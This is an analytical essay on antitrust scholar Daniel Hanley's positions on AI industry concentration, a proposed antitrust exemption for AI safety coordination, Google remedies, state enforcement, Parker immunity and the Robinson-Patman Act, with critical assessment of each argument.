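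Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can elect a majority of its directors, so investors don't control the board either.

However, both companies still need enormous amounts of computing power. In January 2025 Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to host OpenAI, which has since signed large contracts with Oracle and Amazon. In November 2025 Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing power from Microsoft, in addition to what it used from Amazon and Google. Each developer can now make several suppliers compete for its business, which makes it hard for any one supplier to dictate terms. But most of those suppliers are the companies that von Thun and Hanley were worried about, and some own shares in the developers they supply.

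OpenAI and Anthropic now face similar complaints themselves. Other companies pay to build applications on their models, and the two increasingly sell applications of their own. Ramzanali and Wheeler wanted to bar model builders from using unfair differences in price, speed or quality to hold back competitors. Von Thun and Hanley had proposed much the same rule for cloud companies. In 2024 they had already asked whether OpenAI's store for customised chatbots would challenge existing app stores or create a new kind of dependence.

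### The case against intervening

Some of the deals that von Thun and Hanley wanted to restrict may have helped competition. Barnett (2026), a law professor at the University of Southern California, discusses the large platforms' AI investments in terms of "hedging and seeding". A company hedges when it backs several start-ups because it can't tell which technology will succeed. It seeds when it funds the growth of young companies, which may become its customers. In both cases, start-ups get money and computing power that they might not find elsewhere.

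Anthropic, for example, was a small company in 2023 and used Amazon's and Google's money to become a serious competitor to Google. If regulators had blocked both investments, other investors might have stepped in, but few could have offered billions of dollars and a supply of scarce chips. Banning exclusive terms would have been less risky than banning the investments, because Anthropic could have kept the money.

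The usual reply is that waiting has risks too. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that a long delay could entrench the large technology companies and weaken the United States against China. Baer and Wheeler argue in *Too little, too late* that enforcement after the fact can't keep up with technology markets.

Von Thun and Hanley had also complained that antitrust cases take too long. The European Commission's case over Google's shopping service took seven years, and the appeals lasted until September 2024. American monopolisation cases can take five years or more. They therefore favoured laws that set out in advance what dominant platforms must not do, such as the European Union's Digital Markets Act. In 2024, however, the Commission had not yet applied that act to any cloud service.

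Slow enforcement isn't always a reason to act sooner, though. A lawsuit filed in October 2024 against OpenAI's exclusive contract with Microsoft would barely have begun when Microsoft gave up the exclusivity three months later. The three largest cloud companies have kept their position for much longer, so the argument for early rules is stronger for them than for any particular partnership. In December 2026, regulators in America and Europe were still investigating the risk of monopoly in key parts of the AI industry, according to *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026).

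### The antitrust exemption for AI safety talks

People other than Hanley appear to have written most of the institute's later work on AI. Von Thun, Radsch and Nie covered much of the same ground without him in *AI and Market Concentration*. The institute also published *Engineering the Cloud Commons*, a 2025 report on cloud computing, and *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway*, a November 2026 report on AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for their users. It is unconfirmed whether Hanley worked on either report, the institute's September 2026 newsletter on IBM, or its comment on surveillance pricing.

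Hanley joined the argument over AI safety that autumn. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption so that they could slow down development together. A company that slows down alone may lose customers to one that doesn't, so each has a reason to want an agreement. But an agreement between competitors to hold back their products is close to what the Sherman Act was written to stop, and it could also protect the companies already in front.

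The Trump administration took the second view, as its phrase "moat-digging" suggests. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for more safety regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. In Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*, another senior American official was more cautious, saying enforcers needed to hear more about the proposed cooperation before deciding whether it was a problem.

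Hanley and Rao also opposed the exemption, which Washington Monthly's summary of their October article calls "a ruse". This put Hanley on the same side as an administration he rarely agrees with. He and Rao still offered a way to structure safety talks until "real leadership arrives in Washington", which suggests they saw the pace of AI development as a matter for government and wanted only a temporary arrangement between companies.

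Companies in other industries already agree on safety standards, for example for building materials and electrical products. In *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity*, Hovenkamp (2026) used such standards to question a view he attributed to Lina Khan, that existing law can deal with dangerous AI products. Courts and the FTC would act only after a product had caused harm. If acting afterward were enough, he argued, it would be hard to explain why so many industries also have bodies that set standards beforehand.

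Hanley wants courts to abandon the rule of reason, which makes the question harder for him. Under that test, AI companies could defend a safety agreement by showing that its benefits outweigh the harm to competition. If flat bans replaced it, even a useful safety agreement might need permission from Congress. He would probably accept that, since he thinks elected legislators should decide who may coordinate with whom. Open Markets has also supported an antitrust exemption, urging the FTC in 2024 to endorse one for workers, contractors and small companies that join together against more powerful businesses.

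## Break-ups, state enforcement and fairness, 2025 to 2026

After Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, Hanley lost most of his likely allies in federal enforcement. Khan left the FTC, and in March Trump dismissed its two remaining Democratic commissioners. By December the agency had only two members, both Republicans, according to Mayer Brown's *Five Must-Watch Antitrust Storylines for 2026* (2025). That year Hanley wrote more about what plaintiffs could still win under existing law and who could sue if federal agencies would not.

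The administration kept the Biden-era merger guidelines, as Mayer Brown noted, and continued the federal cases against the big technology companies. The clearest change was in mergers, where Mondaq's *Do the Enforcement Choices Match the America First Antitrust Rhetoric* describes a return to the older practice of settling with companies instead of trying to block their deals.

### Six kinds of case under existing law

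In October 2025 the institute published Hanley's brief *The Enduring Force of the Federal Antitrust Laws*. It covers six kinds of conduct and is a guide for the White House, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs. Hanley said in the institute's *New Expert Brief Details the Enduring Power of U.S. Antitrust Laws* (2025) that these laws "still have a lot of teeth".

In *Philadelphia National Bank* (1963), the Supreme Court stopped two of Philadelphia's largest banks from merging because together they would have held at least 30% of the local market. Courts presume such mergers are illegal, and Hanley adds that cost savings don't make them legal. In 2021 he had wanted Congress to restore rules like this, and now he was telling enforcers that this one still applied. Both positions make sense, because the Court never overruled the presumption but later decisions made it easier to rebut.

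Tying means selling one product only on condition that the buyer also takes another. Under *Jefferson Parish* (1984), it is illegal per se, but the plaintiff must first prove that the seller has market power in the product buyers want. The hospital in that case won because its market share, about 30%, was too small. Hanley's recent examples both involve Google. A jury found that Google had tied its app store to its payment system, and in April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema found that it had tied its advertising exchange to the software that publishers use to sell advertising space.

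He is too confident about this rule. In 2025 a federal judge in California dismissed a claim that Hermès made shoppers buy other goods before it would offer them a Birkin handbag, as DLA Piper's *Inside Competition* (2025) reported. The Network Law Review's *Antitrust Antidote* (2025) called the dismissal "yet another" lower court decision declining to treat tying as illegal per se.

Exclusive deals are illegal when they shut competitors out of enough of the market. Microsoft lost a case in 2001 over contracts that kept a rival browser away from internet users. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had broken the law by paying Apple and others billions of dollars a year to make its search engine the default. Hanley thinks the law on these deals heavily favours plaintiffs. But both courts considered the company's justifications before rejecting them, which is close to the method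 he had called useless a few months before the Google ruling. The plaintiffs in both cases were also governments, which can afford to hire economists.

**Price-fixing and wage-fixing.** Agreements between competitors on prices or wages are illegal whatever the reason. In *Socony-Vacuum* (1940), the Supreme Court refused to consider the oil companies' argument that they were ending ruinous competition. How this rule applies to pricing software is unsettled. Wilson Sonsini's *Global Cartel Law Quarterly* (2025) describes an appeals court ruling that hotels don't break the law just because each subscribes to the same pricing program. Hanley wants enforcers to pursue algorithmic price-fixing, but under that ruling they would need evidence of an agreement.

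The Robinson-Patman Act of 1936 restricts price discrimination, in which a supplier charges competing shops different prices for the same goods. In the leading case, *Morton Salt* (1948), the Supreme Court ruled against a salt company whose largest discounts went to a few grocery chains.

The Clayton Act bars anyone from serving on the boards of two competing companies. In 1953 a federal court applied the ban to a director of both Sears and the tyre maker B.F. Goodrich. The law exempts companies that barely compete, such as when one has less than about $5.1 million in competing sales, according to Bloomberg Government's *Clayton Act Scrutiny's Rise Calls for Board Interlock Review*. Hanley credits renewed enforcement with dozens of resignations since 2022.

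### Must a court break up a monopolist?

In August 2025, Hanley argued in The Sling's *Antitrust Liability Obligates Structural Change* that a court that finds a company liable must order a structural remedy, meaning one that changes what the company owns. He wanted Google to sell its Chrome browser or its advertising business, and thought some form of restructuring was more likely than not.

He relied on Supreme Court decisions from the mid-twentieth century. In one, the Court said that judges are "authorized, indeed required" to order effective relief, even if it hurts private interests. In another, from 1944, it said it would order a break-up "where the creation of the combination is itself the violation".

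These decisions support less than Hanley claims. An effective remedy need not be a break-up, and the 1944 sentence concerns companies that had combined illegally, where undoing the combination is the obvious solution. Google, by contrast, built Chrome itself, and Mehta had ruled against its contracts. Hanley's closing phrase, about winning a lawsuit and losing a cause, comes from a 1947 case against International Salt, in which the Court upheld an order that regulated how the company leased and sold its machines but didn't break it up. Hanley also wrote that judges have broad discretion over remedies, which is hard to reconcile with a duty to choose one kind.

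Mehta announced his remedy on 2 September 2025, about two weeks after the essay. He refused to make Google sell Chrome, which he said the company hadn't used to carry out the illegal restraints. He banned exclusive contracts for its search engine, browser and AI assistant, but let it keep paying to be the default. He also ordered it to share some search data with competitors. He wrote that courts should approach remedies with "a healthy dose of humility" and that he had no expertise in search engines, online advertising or generative AI.

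Mehta probably had the stronger legal argument. Hanley's worry about the result is still reasonable, because Google kept its browser, its users and most of the advantages it had built up while breaking the law. A critic in The Sling pointed out that Mehta could also have made Google give up assets it had gained illegally.

Herbert Hovenkamp, a leading antitrust scholar, had argued that judges should first consider simple injunctions, which order a company to stop or change what it does. Hanley called him a "Big Tech sympathizer", which doesn't answer his argument. Morgan (2026), in *Looking Ahead on US Antitrust Enforcement and Tech*, found that courts still preferred remedies that change a company's behaviour, in line with Hovenkamp's view.

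### The case for the states

Hanley had already made a case for going around Washington. In April 2025, in The Sling's *State Antimonopoly Enforcement Must Be a Guardian of American Democracy*, he pointed out that Iowa passed an antitrust law in 1888, two years before Congress did. He listed five things states could do:

- ban non-compete clauses and minimum resale prices, as Maryland did with resale prices after the Supreme Court relaxed the federal rule in 2007
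- sue to stop mergers, under the Clayton Act or their own laws
- let workers and small businesses set standards together
- make dominant companies common carriers, as Ohio was trying to do with Google
- declare specific practices to be unfair methods of competition, a power he said 12 attorneys general hold.

The last of these is closest to the bright-line rules he wanted from Congress, but one official would make the decision instead of a legislature.

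Hanley's best example of a state victory is weaker than he made it sound. He wrote that Colorado and Washington State had stopped the merger of the grocery chains Kroger and Albertsons. A Washington court did block it in December 2024, but a federal judge in Oregon blocked it the same day at the FTC's request. Colorado's judge hadn't reached a final decision when the companies dropped the deal.

Hanley admitted that state legal departments are short of staff and money. States can also side with large companies. The Open Markets Institute records that he accused Delaware's lawmakers of serving corporate interests with a 2025 bill, and that he wanted Congress to end the state's control over American corporate law.

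Others came to share Hanley's interest in state enforcement. In the March speech *2026 ABA Antitrust Spring Meeting* (2026), Colorado's attorney general said the Justice Department's ability to enforce antitrust law was "being destroyed" and discussed how states should respond. The Federal Bar Association's *Antitrust Trends* (2026) called state attorneys general the "new frontier" of enforcement.

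### Parker immunity and bargaining across an industry

The idea of letting workers and small businesses set standards together depends on Parker immunity, a doctrine that shields state policy from federal antitrust law. It comes from *Parker v. Brown* (1943), in which the Supreme Court upheld a California programme that held back part of the raisin crop to keep prices up. If the growers had done this on their own, they would have formed a cartel. The Court decided that Congress had not meant the Sherman Act to restrain the states.

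A state can't simply give private companies permission to fix prices. Since 1980 the Supreme Court has required the state to say clearly that it means to replace competition, and to actively supervise what the companies then do. In 2015 the Court applied the supervision requirement to a state dental board because practising dentists controlled it.

Hanley's favourite example is nail salons in New York, where workers breathe toxic chemicals and earn very little. He first used it in *More States Should Take Advantage of an Antitrust Doctrine*, an October 2023 essay. A salon that pays more and installs better ventilation has to raise its prices, and may then lose customers to a salon that does neither. If the owners all agreed to raise wages and prices, they would break antitrust law. Under Parker immunity, the state could create a council to set wages and standards for every salon, and officials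 would review its decisions. The salons would then compete on service instead of low pay, though customers would probably pay more.

Hanley and Brian Callaci, the institute's chief economist, developed this into a 2025 paper on sectoral bargaining, in which workers and employers negotiate for a whole industry instead of one workplace at a time. The Open Markets Institute's *A Roadmap to Sectoral Bargaining Through Parker Immunity* supports the approach on the grounds that federal labour law does little for workers scattered among many small employers, and that antitrust law often treats independent contractors who act together as a cartel.

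However, Parker immunity is a defence only against antitrust law. OnLabor's *Building Worker Power in a Precarious Federal Landscape* says that federal labour law largely prevents states from creating full sectoral bargaining in the private sector. States have instead set up boards of workers, employers and officials, such as California's for fast food and Minnesota's for nursing homes. Hanley and Callaci's plan is more promising for independent contractors, because federal labour law doesn't cover them.

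Hanley and Callaci's historical model is the National Industrial Recovery Act, a New Deal law that let industries write codes on wages and competition until the Supreme Court struck it down in May 1935. They call it a serious but imperfect attempt at democratic control of markets. *Zombie Antitrust*, from the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, describes it as an effort to raise prices by reducing competition. Fifteen days after the Court's decision, Texas congressman Wright Patman introduced a bill to bring back part of the law.

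### The Robinson-Patman Act and the price of fairness

Patman's campaign led to the Robinson-Patman Act of 1936. Its main target was A&P, a grocery chain that used its size to get lower prices from suppliers than independent shops could. Bork called the Act "the Typhoid Mary of Antitrust", and federal agencies rarely enforced it for decades. The FTC revived it in December 2024 by suing Southern Glazer's, a wine and spirits distributor, and then sued PepsiCo. The Trump administration's FTC dropped one of these cases and continued the other, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Stop Making Sense* (2026).

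Suppose a cereal maker charges a national chain $2.40 a box and independent grocers $3.00. Each adds 60 cents to cover its own costs. Delivering to the chain by the truckload saves the maker 20 cents a box, and the Act allows a discount of that size. The other 40 cents is illegal if it may harm competition between the chain and the grocers, unless the maker was matching a competitor's offer. The maker must therefore narrow the gap to 20 cents, and can do so in several ways:

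| What the maker does | Shelf price at the chain | Shelf price at the grocer |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the illegal discount | $3.00 | $3.60 |
| Raises the chain's price | $3.40 | $3.60 |
| Cuts the grocers' price | $3.00 | $3.20 |
| Changes both, for the same total revenue | $3.08 | $3.28 |

The last row applies if the chain sells 80% of the cereal and sales don't shift. The chain's customers would pay 8 cents more and the grocers' customers 32 cents less, so shoppers would spend the same overall.

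The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, expects the chain's price to rise. ITIF's *No, Reviving the Robinson-Patman Act Will Not Lead to More Competition* (2024) gives an example from the 1930s, in which A&P would have had to pay 82 cents instead of 75 for 144 packs of matches and would have passed the increase on. There is good reason to expect this, because a supplier that must offer every discount to everyone has less reason to offer any. But an article on ProMarket explains that a chain that could make or import cereal itself can bargain for a low price while local shops pay more. Some of the chain's advantage may therefore come from bargaining power rather than lower operating costs.

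ITIF also criticises the *Morton Salt* decision because any customer could get the largest discount by buying 50,000 cases, but only five chains could realistically buy that much. A stronger objection is that the FTC also used the Act against small businesses. In one case it pursued 23 car-parts dealers that had joined together to buy at a discount, which is the kind of cooperation Hanley wants to protect.

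Callaci, Hanley and Vaheesan (2025), in *The Robinson-Patman Act as a Fair Competition Measure*, argue that Congress never made low prices the only aim of the law, though they accept that the Act looks suspect if that is the standard. They note that Congress gave workers the right to form unions even though higher wages can raise prices, and say it similarly passed the Act to protect suppliers and independent shops from powerful chains. They also say that the Act's allowance for cost savings lets efficient companies keep the discounts they have earned.

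This is a coherent answer, but it moves the argument from economics to politics, because someone has to decide how much more shoppers should pay to keep independent grocers open. The institute was less frank when it launched Hanley's October brief. It promised that existing laws could reduce prices, and its recommendations included equal prices for Walmart and small retailers. In the cereal example, equal prices would reduce what the grocers' customers pay, but probably not what Walmart's customers pay.

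That November, Hovenkamp (2026) warned in *Antitrust Policy After Trump* that "fairness" can become a way to protect special interests. In his view, low prices and high output help consumers and workers, while small competitors often benefit from high prices and low output, because high prices help them survive. He accepts that concentrated political power is a legitimate concern, but says the antitrust statutes provide no way to measure it. He also argues that only the Federal Trade Commission Act mentions unfairness, and that the Robinson-Patman Act gives no general power to pursue unfair practices.

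Hanley had also tried to define fairness in an article on sport, written with Tara Pincock and published in the Washington and Lee Law Review Online (2026). Pincock helped write the original lawsuit against Google, according to the Open Markets Institute. Athletes compete hard, but a sprinter who takes banned drugs has cheated even if the crowd enjoys a faster race. According to the Open Markets Institute's *Rules of the Game*, Pincock and Hanley argue that antitrust law likewise lets a company win by making a better product, but not through deception or coercion.

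The comparison explains well why a good result for consumers might not excuse the method. It is less useful for price discrimination, where people disagree about whether a large buyer's discount is more like doping or training harder. Pincock and Hanley concede that the analogy isn't perfect. In March 2026 Hanley discussed the theme with students at Harvard Law School, raising questions such as whether athletes should be able to earn from their talent and whether people should have the right to repair what they own.

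### The forecast for 2026

In ProMarket's forecasts for 2026, Hanley wrote that the administration was treating merger law as an invitation to make a deal, and he expected that "not much will change". He counted four merger cases from the Justice Department in the administration's first year, all settled, and nine from the FTC, five of them settled. He also cited allegations that lobbyists had persuaded the White House to overrule Gail Slater, the head of antitrust at the Justice Department, and let Hewlett Packard Enterprise buy Juniper Networks.

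His solution was for Congress or the states to ban every merger above a certain value and allow every merger below it, so that lobbyists would have nothing to negotiate. As evidence, he said that mergers in cement and grocery manufacturing fell by more than 60% between 1967 and 1972, when the FTC used similar thresholds. The rule would be cheap to enforce, but it would let a town's only two hospitals merge if they were small enough. The 30% presumption in his own brief would probably apply to that merger.

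The forecast about Washington held up well. Hovenkamp describes Slater as a principled conservative whom the administration forced out, and blames White House interference for a weak settlement with Live Nation, the concert company that owns Ticketmaster. Several states pursued the case anyway and won a jury verdict, though the litigation continues. Their win supports Hanley's faith in the states better than the Kroger case did. But states sometimes settle too, as they did over Paramount's takeover of Warner Brothers Discovery.
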